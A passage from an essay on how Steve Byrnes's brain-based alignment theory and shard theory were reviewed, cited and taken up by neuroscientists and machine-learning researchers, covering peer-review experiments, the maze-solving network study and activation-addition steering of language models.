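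The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, whereas two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had rerun the process.

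Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, followed up its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is reasonably encouraging for anyone who mainly wants referees to catch serious faults, though citations are a rough measure of correctness.

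Disagreement between referees isn't always a failure. An editor who sends Byrnes's theory to a hypothalamus researcher and a reinforcement-learning researcher wants them to notice different things. The first might recommend rejection because of the anatomy while the second praises the model, and both could be right. The agreement studies mainly show that readers can learn little about a paper from a single accept-or-reject decision. They don't show how useful the written reports were to the paper's author.

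More recent experiments have tried to improve those reports. The organisers of the 2025 ICLR conference randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews to receive feedback from an AI system, which flagged vague comments and apparent misunderstandings of the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul, Silberg and colleagues report in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025) that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The experiment didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors.

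AI can also look for errors that referees missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon, Izzo and colleagues used a language model to check peer-reviewed machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and calculations. The model flagged an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes from across the study and confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor.

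Byrnes now shows almost all his finished drafts to language models and asks them to look for mistakes, among other things. At the end of 2025 he said their advice was usually bad but sometimes helpful. Models have improved a lot since then, and they know far more neuroscience than a typical forum reader. They may soon reduce the disadvantage of publishing without a specialist referee, at least by catching claims that contradict well-known findings.

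### What a fair comparison would need

Schroter and colleagues had inserted the errors in their test papers themselves, so they could calculate that reviewers found 29% of them. Nobody knows how many errors Byrnes's series or the shard theory essays contained in 2022, so we can't calculate what share forum readers found or meaningfully compare a list of successful forum corrections with the reviewers' 29%.

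The tasks also differ. The *BMJ* reviewers were looking for faults of method in medical papers, and a careful reader could find most of those faults in the text. Many of the likely faults in a theory of the brain are omissions, which a specialist may find more easily than a planted error. No referee study described here tested long theoretical work that combines two fields.

Byrnes, Pope and Turner probably lost little by skipping referees for checks of their logic, arithmetic and machine learning, because many people with the right skills read their work and some commented in detail. An academic psychologist also wrote a substantial critique of shard theory, which two or three referees might not have produced.

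The anatomical errors are different, because a specialist would probably have recognised at least some of them in 2022. Byrnes came to see that long passages were wrong after reading more neuroscience. A single referee might have missed most of the errors and still helped him more than the forum comments did. But an editor would have had to choose a referee who knew the basal ganglia, and a machine-learning conference might easily have failed to do that.

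Researchers could test this by giving the 2022 text of Byrnes's fifth post, without the changelog, to several neuroscientists and counting how many of his since-corrected mistakes they find. They could give the same text to alignment researchers and to current language models. The list of known mistakes would be incomplete, since it contains only those Byrnes has noticed or accepted. But the neuroscientists might add to it, and Byrnes would get the expert review of the post's anatomical claims that the forum didn't provide.

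## How academic neuroscientists responded

Neuroscientists can read a theory, and accept or reject it, without commenting on a forum, so we can't infer from the shortage of expert corrections under Byrnes's posts whether they noticed his work. Some did, and a few have discussed it publicly. Their statements are better evidence than Byrnes's impression that many neuroscientists know his ideas.

### The NeuroAI roadmap

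The fullest response is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with about 100 pages of text. NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The lead author works at a philanthropic foundation, and the 14 co-authors include neuroscientists at Stanford, New York University, the Allen Institute and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

They wanted to know how neuroscience could make AI safer. Many existing proposals were in what they call grey literature, such as white papers, blog posts and short presentations, and they set out to put these on more solid ground. They described each approach in detail, worked out which risks it might reduce, judged whether it was feasible, and recommended further research.

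Mineault and colleagues give Byrnes's series about a page, in a chapter on finding out what the brain's learning systems are trained to do. They describe the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, and Byrnes's plan to copy some human social instincts, edit them and install them in an AGI. They say they are outlining the proposal for neuroscientists who might like it but don't follow AI safety research. In their conclusion, they count it among a few "prescient proposals" that brought separate fields together.

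Neuroscientists directly cited the Alignment Forum version of a series of blog posts because they thought their colleagues should know about it. They also borrowed some of its vocabulary, describing regions beneath the cortex as likely "steering" regions when discussing recent surveys of brain cell types.

Mineault and colleagues did not evaluate Byrnes's theory separately because, they write, it overlaps so much with other proposals in their roadmap. They call it a "valuable synthesis and accessible introduction" to neuroscience for people in AI safety, but they don't say whether it is right. For example, they repeat Byrnes's estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch without saying whether they believe it.

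They name two sources of overlap. One is a 2019 paper by Blake Richards and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists should study the brain as engineers study neural networks, by asking about its architecture, learning rules and the objectives it learns to meet. The other is the work of Sarma and colleagues, who divide human values into a part shared with other mammals, a part from human cognition, and a part from social and cultural evolution.

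Both frameworks resemble Byrnes's theory in outline, but neither, as Mineault and colleagues describe it, explains how an innate circuit could respond to a concept that the cortex has learned. Byrnes explains this with a set of predictors that let the mere thought of a friend trigger a "person" signal in the brainstem. These predictors are probably the most original part of his theory, but the roadmap doesn't examine them because it treats the whole theory as a restatement of earlier work.

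Mineault and colleagues also seem not to have fully settled what Byrnes meant. He describes the predictors' output as a scorecard with many entries. In their summary of his series, they place this scorecard in the Learning Subsystem, as a set of short-term predictions. A few pages earlier, they use the same term for the brain's innate rewards, such as those for food, water and sleep. Byrnes's theory depends on keeping learned predictions apart from innate rewards, so he would probably have noticed this in a draft. He isn't among the reviewers they thank by name, though they also thank dozens of people they don't name.

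### What the roadmap implies for Byrnes's plan

The rest of the chapter is a more useful test of Byrnes's research programme, though most of it isn't about him. Before developers can copy human social instincts, someone must find out what those instincts reward. Mineault and colleagues consider several ways to do this and find problems with all of them.

One is to work backwards from dopamine. On the standard account, some dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, δ, which is the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go:

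δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*) is the future reward the animal expects from its current situation, *V*(*s*′) is what it expects from the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A researcher who could measure δ and estimate *V* could solve for the reward, *r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′), and so learn what the brain treats as rewarding. In practice, dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their signals change over time and with internal states such as hunger.

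Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behaviour. It works only for small problems and relies on assumptions about the animal's rationality that probably don't hold. A third method is to trace the circuits directly, which researchers have begun to do in fruit flies and in the parts of the mouse brain that regulate social needs.

Mineault and colleagues also found surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes innate rewards. Many human studies use simple gambling tasks for money, which reveal little about why people enjoy affection or want to look after children. Researchers understand food rewards fairly well, partly because of interest in treating obesity, but they don't understand social instincts as well.

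These findings support Byrnes's choice of question, which is neglected and which the roadmap also describes as important. But they weaken his prospects of confirming his account of friendship, because most of the evidence he would need doesn't exist yet. Even a very well-informed referee could therefore have told him only which steps were plausible.

The chapter doesn't discuss shard theory, although a theory about how reward builds values would have fitted there.

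### Adam Marblestone's support

Adam Marblestone co-wrote the roadmap and has since become the most prominent advocate of Byrnes's theory. He was a research scientist on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up scientific projects too large for a university laboratory. At the end of 2025, Byrnes named Marblestone as a collaborator in *My AGI safety research*, but this doesn't show that they were already working together when the roadmap came out a year earlier.

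Marblestone had reached similar conclusions long before he promoted Byrnes's. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued that the brain trains itself with many cost functions, which are formulas that measure how badly a learning system is doing. In their view, evolution shaped these functions to suit each animal's way of life. The functions differ between brain areas, change over time, and can help an animal build complex lessons on simpler ones.

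Marblestone seems to have learned something from Byrnes's blog series, although it isn't why he agrees with Byrnes on the general picture. In his *Asterisk* essay, which builds on Byrnes's two-part model of the brain, he calls Byrnes's account of how innate circuits use learned concepts the most surprising part of the theory. His example is the shame he would feel after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires.

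The essay is also the nearest thing to a published assessment of the theory by someone with a background in neuroscience. Marblestone considers it "far from validated in its details" but thinks several findings support it:

- A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.
- Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact afterwards. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another that helps control mating.
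- Young songbirds learn by comparing their own singing with a memory of an older bird's song. Their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own part of a learning centre. This looks like an old and simple version of the many separate training signals that Byrnes proposes.

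Marblestone explained why cell types matter in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. To wire an innate reflex, the genome has to get one particular group of neurons to connect to another without learning. The most likely way is to give the two groups distinctive proteins that make them join when they meet, which requires many specialised cell types. A network that learns can repeat a few cell types, much as a programmer can add layers to an artificial network with little extra code.

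This argument supports the theory's claim about innate circuits better than its claim that the cortex starts out random. The hypothalamus controls body temperature, hormones and thirst, so we would expect it to contain many specialised cells whether or not the cortex starts out random. The studies of loneliness and mating show that innate social circuits exist, which few of Byrnes's critics deny. The cortex could still begin life with some useful settings, as the commenter who asked about newborn opossums suggested.

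The songbird evidence is closer to what Byrnes needs, because the reward depends on something the bird has learned. But it also fits other accounts. In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues describe the same experiments without using Byrnes's theory. They suggest that higher brain areas learn to recognise features of the world, such as a good match to the tutor's song, and may send that information to dopamine neurons. To support Byrnes's version over the others, an experimenter would have to show that an innate signal trains a predictor in the bird, and identify that signal.

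Marblestone writes that the details of the anatomy and social instincts in Byrnes's theory are not fully worked out, and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He thinks this work would take large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years. He may well be right, but he has long campaigned for such projects, and he told Patel that he wants to map the entire mouse brain.

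### Why laboratories haven't taken it up

Marblestone told Patel that he was "recently obsessed" with Byrnes's theories. Patel found it remarkable that a former physicist had made these connections, and Marblestone attributed this partly to academic incentives. A professor who became interested in the theory would have to work out what experiment to run next, how to publish on it, and how to train a graduate student on it, which is hard because the work is very speculative.

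This explanation doesn't depend on where Byrnes published, because a neuroscientist who found the same theory in a journal would still have to design the experiment and persuade a funder to pay for it. But it does suggest that, besides a clearer summary, Byrnes could offer neuroscientists a short list of experiments that a laboratory could finish within a few years, with the results that would count against his theory.

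Marblestone has other reasons to be enthusiastic. The theory resembles his own, he knows its author, and it strengthens the case for brain mapping. He also isn't currently a university researcher, so the incentives he describes apply less to him. That probably makes it easier for him to spend time on Byrnes's ideas, but his interest is weaker evidence of what professors think of them.

### Richards, George and Kording

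Byrnes has also tried to start discussions with particular researchers by responding to their public statements. When a reader asked him in 2022 which neuroscientists he considered interested in algorithms and close to AI, he named Tim Behrens, Jeff Hawkins, Josh Tenenbaum, Konrad Kording, Peter Dayan, Randall O'Reilly and every neuroscientist at DeepMind.

The question came up under *Response to Blake Richards*, a post Byrnes wrote after Richards gave a podcast interview. Byrnes agreed with most of what Richards said about making AI models larger but disagreed strongly with him about AGI. Richards, who works at McGill University and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was lead author on the 2019 paper that Mineault and colleagues said overlapped with Byrnes's work. He has studied how the cortex might learn in a way similar to artificial neural networks, and Byrnes had read many of his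 papers and found them very interesting.

Richards does not seem to have replied in public. One forum reader thought he had misused the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns how learning algorithms perform across all possible problems. Byrnes pointed out that Richards had specifically avoided this mistake. Richards had said in the interview that the problems we care about are a very different set.

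In July 2023, Richards and three co-authors published "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" in the magazine *Noema*. The essay makes it very unlikely that Byrnes had changed Richards's mind about the danger, though it wasn't an answer to Byrnes.

Dileep George is another researcher whose view of the brain is close to Byrnes's. He founded Numenta with Hawkins in 2005, later started his own AI company, and joined DeepMind in 2022. He and Byrnes both think that the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm, that large language models are the wrong route to AGI, and that the cortical algorithm might be the right one. George wants to discover how that algorithm works, and Byrnes is afraid that George or someone like him will succeed before anyone knows how to give safe motivations to an AI that uses it.

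Byrnes spent most of eight working days on a post addressed to George, again prompted by a podcast interview. He couldn't remember George ever discussing what would motivate an AGI, so he listed seven positions George might hold and answered each one. The positions ranged from leaving motivation out of the system to dealing with the problem when it arises. He also invited George to describe any solution he had, ideally in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

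Byrnes argued with seven possible versions of George's view. This was a sensible way to start a conversation but a poor substitute for an actual exchange, and George doesn't appear to have answered publicly. Part of the discussion that followed was about whether large language models would lead to AGI, a question Byrnes had deliberately set aside.

Kording did reply to Byrnes, in what Byrnes describes as an unusually lengthy argument on Twitter in 2025. It followed a paper by Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu on how AI might affect work, and it concerned the economics of superintelligence rather than the brain. Byrnes says he doesn't seem to have changed Kording's mind. Kording had co-written the 2016 paper on cost functions with Marblestone, and he could presumably accept much of Byrnes's neuroscience and still think him wrong about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

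In all three cases, the known disagreement was about AI. These researchers were well qualified to judge Byrnes's claims about the cortex, but he had mainly tried to persuade them about AGI or its consequences. Their silence or disagreement is therefore weak evidence for or against his neuroscience, and so is Hawkins's disagreement with him.

### A podcast and a correction

Byrnes had a more direct chance to explain his theory to neuroscientists in October 2022, when Paul Middlebrooks interviewed him for 91 minutes on Brain Inspired, a podcast about neuroscience and AI (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022). Byrnes had recommended the podcast to the reader who asked how to follow researchers in that area. Middlebrooks based the discussion on the introductory series, which Byrnes had finished five months earlier.

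The invitation came sooner than most journals would have published even one paper from the series. It shows that someone who follows the field closely thought his listeners would be interested, but there is no evidence that the interview changed anyone's view. The interview also didn't lead to a run of similar invitations. By Byrnes's count, his second and third podcast interviews came in 2025, both on programmes about the dangers of AI.

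The clearest case of a neuroscientist engaging with a specific claim is Nathaniel Daw's correction about the 2019 dopamine experiment, which changed Byrnes's mind. The exchange was narrow, but it tested the theory more than the much longer arguments about AGI did, because it removed a piece of Byrnes's evidence.

Byrnes's private correspondence may contain more exchanges like this. But other readers can't use a private opinion to judge the theory.

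### A recent review that doesn't cite the theories

If the theories had become part of ordinary neuroscience, we would expect to find them in papers by people who don't know their authors. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review published in October after peer review, is a useful place to look. It compares how engineers and animals prevent learning from causing harm, and it covers innate knowledge, reward, fear and the design of AI systems.

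None of the 93 references in Mahajan and Seymour's paper is to Byrnes, Pope, Turner or a forum post. Mahajan and Seymour do cite work that no journal had reviewed, including several preprints, two doctoral theses and a conference presentation. A simple rule against informal sources is therefore not a good explanation for the omission, although they may still distinguish between a preprint and a blog.

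The review's subject may explain more. For Mahajan and Seymour, safety mostly means that the learner avoids injury, whereas Byrnes is worried about an AGI harming other people. Much of the review concerns different ways of being cautious. An animal might try to maximise its average reward or might give special weight to the worst outcomes, and Mahajan and Seymour use such differences to explain anxiety and avoidance. A review could cover all this thoroughly without a theory of how people come to care about their friends.

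But some of the material is directly relevant to the premise that Byrnes's theory and shard theory share. Mahajan and Seymour write that animals "are not born as blank slates" and discuss innate starting values, which make an animal cautious before it has learned anything. Their example is neophobia, the fear of new things. They treat it as a pessimistic initial estimate of how a new situation will turn out, and link it to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum.

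Byrnes puts the striatum in the part of the brain that learns from scratch, so it would be a problem for his theory if an animal's striatum already contained useful estimates at birth. He could reply that the caution comes from innate circuits elsewhere, which send dopamine signals to a striatum that still has to learn. The evidence in the review doesn't seem to exclude this. A specialist who knew both literatures might be able to say which explanation is better. Mahajan and Seymour were not discussing Byrnes's theory, so they had no particular reason to address the question.

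Mahajan and Seymour's review does cite Beren Millidge, whom Marblestone names as one of the few other researchers linking this view of the brain to alignment. Millidge has also written blog posts about the brain, but the review cites only two journal papers, one on how the brain might handle several kinds of reward and the other on networks that predict events over time. Both are technical and present a specific model that other researchers can use. Those models may have mattered as much as the journal's name in the decision to cite the papers, but one review isn't enough evidence to separate the two.

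Two researchers at Oxford surveyed closely related work in 2026, and their survey passed peer review without needing to mention the theories. This is only one review, so it can't show that neuroscientists in general ignore them.

### Personal contact and published use

Contacting people directly has worked best for Byrnes with those who already shared much of his outlook. It gave him a well-connected supporter in Marblestone, who can explain the theory to audiences that would not read a 15-part series on the Alignment Forum, but it has produced much less published criticism.

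The published responses aren't independent of one another either. Marblestone co-wrote the roadmap, wrote the essay and was the guest in Patel's interview, so a reader of all three might think support for Byrnes is broader than it is. The roadmap's 14 other authors also called his proposal prescient, which is some evidence of wider support, but as far as the public record shows, none of them has since tested it.

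Pope and Turner have had even less attention from neuroscientists. The best-known academic critic of shard theory is Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who came to it through the forum. No neuroscientist seems to have done for shard theory what Marblestone has done for Byrnes's work. Shard theory takes much of its neuroscience from Byrnes, so Marblestone's support for the two-part brain helps it a little, but in his essay he doesn't mention shards or how they might compete.

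## How often the theories were cited, and whether journals would have helped

Neither Byrnes's series nor the main shard theory essay has a reliable citation count. Any count would probably be too low, because forum posts are hard to index and some readers are reluctant to cite them. Citations to Byrnes's series would also be split among the series as a whole, its 15 individual posts on each of two sites, and the versions of the preprint.

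We can still look at individual papers. The NeuroAI roadmap cited Byrnes's series, while Mahajan and Seymour's review cited neither theory.

A third example, *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), is closer to the theories' subject. It argues that developers should model AGI on animals and people. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, wants such systems to have innate traits that make them easier to align, and to learn values in stages from the beginning, as children do. He compares the current practice of training a model first and correcting its behaviour later to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

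Byrnes's theory and shard theory address similar questions. Minai praises the roadmap, which has a page on Byrnes, but mentions neither theory in his argument. He may have skipped that page or not found it useful.

These three papers are too few for an estimate of how often researchers cite the theories. Shard theory's influence on machine learning is easier to trace, because Turner used it to choose experiments and published the results as papers.

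### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In June 2023 Pope told AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, that two research projects were explicitly "shard theory-inspired". He led one, on automatically detecting how training changes a language model's behaviour. Turner led the other, which had begun with a network that solves mazes.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the maze experiments, which Turner proposed and supervised. Another group had trained the network to move a mouse through mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

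Turner saw this as a chance to test shard theory. If rewards build influences that become active in particular situations, the network might have one influence that steers it towards cheese and another that steers it towards the corner. Researchers should then be able to use features of the maze to predict which influence will be stronger, and perhaps find and alter the parts of the network responsible.

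Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. They estimated the probability that it would reach the cheese with a logistic regression:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*c*.

Here *a* is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, *b* is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and *c* is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to go to cheese that was further away. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

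The effect of *c* is the most interesting, because a mouse trying only to reach the cheese quickly would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked through a wall. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. But they also analysed 13 networks, each trained with the cheese in a corner region of a different size. In four of them, *c* had no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction. Each analysis used only about 550 mazes and could have missed a weak effect, so the evidence for this part of the theory is mixed.

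They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of the channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

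The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though rarely to places far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

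Turner wrote on the forum that he and his colleagues had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. The results fit the theory, but many other accounts of learning would also predict that the network might pursue either the cheese or the corner, because the original training never separated the two. The group that trained the network had already shown that it sometimes pursued one and sometimes the other.

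A stronger test would predict in advance which goals a given history of rewards will produce. There is a hint of this in the experiments, where networks trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the two-by-two block there, never pursued cheese outside the corner region. One forum commenter suggested repeating the task with DreamerV3, a newer learning algorithm, and expected future algorithms to look more like pure reward maximisers. If they did, that would count against shard theory as a general account of AI.

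### From the maze to language models

Turner's team next tried to redirect language models in a similar way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition. It works as follows:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at a chosen layer.
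3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a "steering vector".
4. While the model processes a user's prompt, multiply the steering vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer.

If **h** stands for the activations that the user's prompt produces, the model continues with

**h**′ = **h** + *c*(**h**₊ − **h**₋),

where **h**₊ and **h**₋ come from the two contrasting prompts and *c* is the strength. The method doesn't retrain the model or change its weights, and it needs only two short prompts.

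GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, normally produced wedding-related text about 2% of the time. A vector for weddings raised this to more than 90% at the best layer, with almost no effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions. A love-minus-hate vector reduced toxic language by 17% in one model and 5% in another. However, a "Love" vector had little effect unless "Hate" was subtracted from it, and a vector that made GPT-2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't work on a larger model.

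This experiment bears less directly on shard theory than the maze experiment did. It shows that researchers can push a model towards a topic or tone, but a topic isn't necessarily a value, and Turner and colleagues didn't examine how training produced the directions they used. They speculate that the method changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", but didn't test this.

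### How the papers credit shard theory

Neither paper mentions shard theory by name, but the theory's ideas remain. Mini and colleagues conclude that networks like theirs "may be well-understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals", which is close to CHAI's definition of shards. Both papers thank Pope for comments or conversations, and the activation addition paper says some of its text came from an earlier forum post about the method.

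Reluctance to cite forums can't fully explain the omission, because the maze paper's 39 references include one LessWrong post and one Alignment Forum post, both about methods or experiments on neural networks. The authors may have thought that machine-learning referees would accept a technical post more readily than a long essay about human values, or that readers could follow the experiments without the theory.

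Turner's team removed some theory when it wrote up the language-model work. *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, a forum summary of the paper, says that the name "activation addition" replaced the "more theory-laden" name "algebraic value editing". The old name implied that the vectors changed the model's values, while the new one describes only what the researchers did. The change was sensible because the paper hadn't shown that the vectors were values, but it also removed a clue to where the idea came from.

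Turner has said he wouldn't have tried the maze project without shard theory. The theory therefore contributed to both papers, but a citation count wouldn't show either contribution.

### What other researchers used

Activation addition spread quickly. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on controlling model outputs, describes it as a way to get a steering vector without labelled data or extra training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with the term "activation engineering" and calls steering vectors especially prominent in that field. As its title suggests, researchers now also study when these vectors fail.

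Turner also helped develop a successor, which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues present in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method averages the differences over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one pair. The examples contrast behaviours, such as factual and invented answers. The paper passed peer review and appeared in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

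These papers describe steering as a technique for controlling a language model. A researcher can use it without believing that values are shards, or knowing that anyone thinks so. Mathematicians and scientists often keep a useful method and leave behind the speculation that led to it, so the popularity of activation addition is little evidence that machine-learning researchers accept shard theory.

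Pope's own account of the theory also gave them little reason to take it up. His AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, had expected shard theorists to train AI in ways that resembled human childhood, but said their projects looked very different. Pope agreed. He thought current training already resembled human learning closely enough, and that making it more brain-like would either matter little or make AI less safe. He added that people who accept this are in much the same position as other alignment researchers when they choose what to work on.

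If that is right, a machine-learning researcher could ignore shard theory and still do the research it recommends. Some readers also doubted that the theory was new. One LessWrong reviewer thought it mostly restated the common machine-learning view that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner disagreed, because shard theory tries to explain how such rules combine into intelligent behaviour.

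Turner later said he had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory. He felt he wasn't communicating his intuitions well, and he was frustrated when people who didn't seem to understand the theory told him they already knew it. He decided to concentrate on experiments instead. Another reason the techniques spread further than the theory is that one of its two main authors stopped promoting it.

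### Did peer review improve the steering paper?

The activation addition paper shows how a forum result can change as its authors prepare it for academic readers. In an October 2024 version, they reported the best results to date on reducing toxicity and turning negative text positive, and thanked an anonymous ICML referee for "extremely thoughtful comments".

Gavin Leech, a co-author of *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), has since posted a version prepared for the ICLR 2025 conference on his page for the paper. This version no longer claims the best results. On one standard test of toxicity, activation addition achieved a 20% improvement, but the best rival method achieved 29%. On a second test, the figures were 6% and 37%, and activation addition also made the text much less fluent.

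The authors say that better methods had appeared since their first tests and that their new tests were more standardised. We can't tell how much of the change was due to referees. Still, preparing the paper for a conference seems to have produced a more accurate account of the method, and readers of the original forum post would have had to run many experiments to learn the same things.

Leech spent 190 hours on the project, including new experiments, the literature review and turning the post into a paper. His page still lists the work as a preprint. The paper became a standard reference without a journal's approval, whatever the conference decided.

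### Peer-reviewed papers on the same subject

If peer review were the main thing missing from brain-based alignment theories, we would expect similar theories in reviewed venues to do better. Two papers are useful for comparison.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin published "AI Alignment and Human Reward" in 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. He considered whether AI systems should promote what the human reward system treats as rewarding, rather than what people desire or prefer. He found some reason to think such systems would help people live good lives, but said unresolved questions in psychology made this very uncertain. Byrnes, Pope and Turner also distinguish reward from what people want, but they are more interested in how reward produces those wants.

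Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay published "Mammalian Value Systems" in the journal *Informatica* in 2017. They proposed that research on emotions shared by mammals could help describe human values, and so help developers specify an AI's goals. The NeuroAI roadmap compared similar work by Sarma and colleagues with Byrnes's.

Turner's two papers allow a small comparison of all four works, since his team knew shard theory well, studied how reward creates goals, and could have cited any of them. The table shows which of them the papers cited, using the October 2024 version of activation addition. The last row contains four papers, each with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations, that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) chose as the starting point for a study of influential alignment research.

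| Work | Year | Age in 2026 | Form | Citations in maze paper | Citations in activation addition paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma and Hay, "Mammalian Value Systems" | 2017 | 9 years | Reviewed article | 0 | 0 |
| Butlin, "AI Alignment and Human Reward" | 2021 | 5 years | Reviewed conference paper | 0 | 0 |
| Byrnes's series | 2022 | 4 years | Forum posts, later a preprint | 0 | 0 |
| Main shard theory essay | 2022 | 4 years | Forum post | 0 | 0 |
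| Maze paper | 2023 | 3 years | Preprint | – | 1 |
| Activation addition paper | 2023 | 3 years | Preprint | 1 | – |
| Four papers on training AI with human feedback or preferences | 2017–2022 | 4–9 years | Papers and preprints | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A count of 1 means that the paper cites the work at least once. The two papers by Turner's team share several authors, so it is no surprise that they cite each other. The table doesn't show how often other researchers cited any of these works. It does show that two papers left out relevant work by Butlin and by Sarma and Hay, even though that work had been peer-reviewed. The same two papers also left out theories about human values that had not been peer-reviewed.

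### Differences besides peer review

Even complete citation totals for every row would be hard to interpret, because the works differ in several ways that affect citations:

- **Subject.** Butlin and Sarma and Hay discuss what AI systems should value. Activation addition is a method for controlling language models, which many more people work on.
- **Experiments.** The maze and steering papers report results and provide code. Other researchers can compare their own methods with activation addition, and they have to cite it when they do. There is no similar way to run an essay about human values as a baseline.
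- **Authors.** The steering paper's authors included people at Anthropic and at an established AI safety research institute, who could introduce it to colleagues. An author's reputation and contacts might matter as much as a journal's name.
- **Audience.** Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers read different venues, and a paper that spans both fields may have few readers in either.

The first of these differences is especially important because of what alignment research focuses on. The four influential papers in the table are all about getting AI systems to follow human preferences or instructions, mostly in language models. Byrnes explicitly sets language models aside, so most alignment researchers did not need to cite him.

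Age also affects citation counts. An older paper has had more time to collect citations, but researchers in fast-moving fields mostly cite recent work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of the citations in papers on reward modelling, which trains AI to predict human preferences, went to work less than two years old. A paper that attracts few readers in its first two years may therefore never catch up in citations.

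The number of AI safety papers that could cite these theories has also grown sharply. A language model sorted every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by its title and abstract. It labeled nine papers as AI safety in 2019, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. These conferences accepted 149 safety papers in the two calendar years after Butlin's paper was published, 471 in the two after the forum theories of 2022, and 1,114 in the two after Turner's papers of 2023.

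Dividing citations by a work's age wouldn't correct for this. Suppose that Butlin's paper and the activation addition paper from Turner's team had each been cited by 2% of the safety papers in those two years. Butlin's paper would have about three citations and the activation addition paper about 22, even though researchers were equally likely to cite them. A fair comparison would also have to account for subject, because interpretability was the largest category, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026.

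### The sizes of the two literatures

The theories appeared when much of the alignment literature was on forums. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Byrnes had written 32 of the 670 items in the group they labelled "value alignment", second to Stuart Armstrong, who had written 54.

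Publishing on the forum was therefore normal for the kind of work Byrnes, Pope and Turner did. Someone who wanted to reach other alignment theorists in 2022 had good reason to post there. Those theorists could respond with their own posts, which citation indexes mostly miss.

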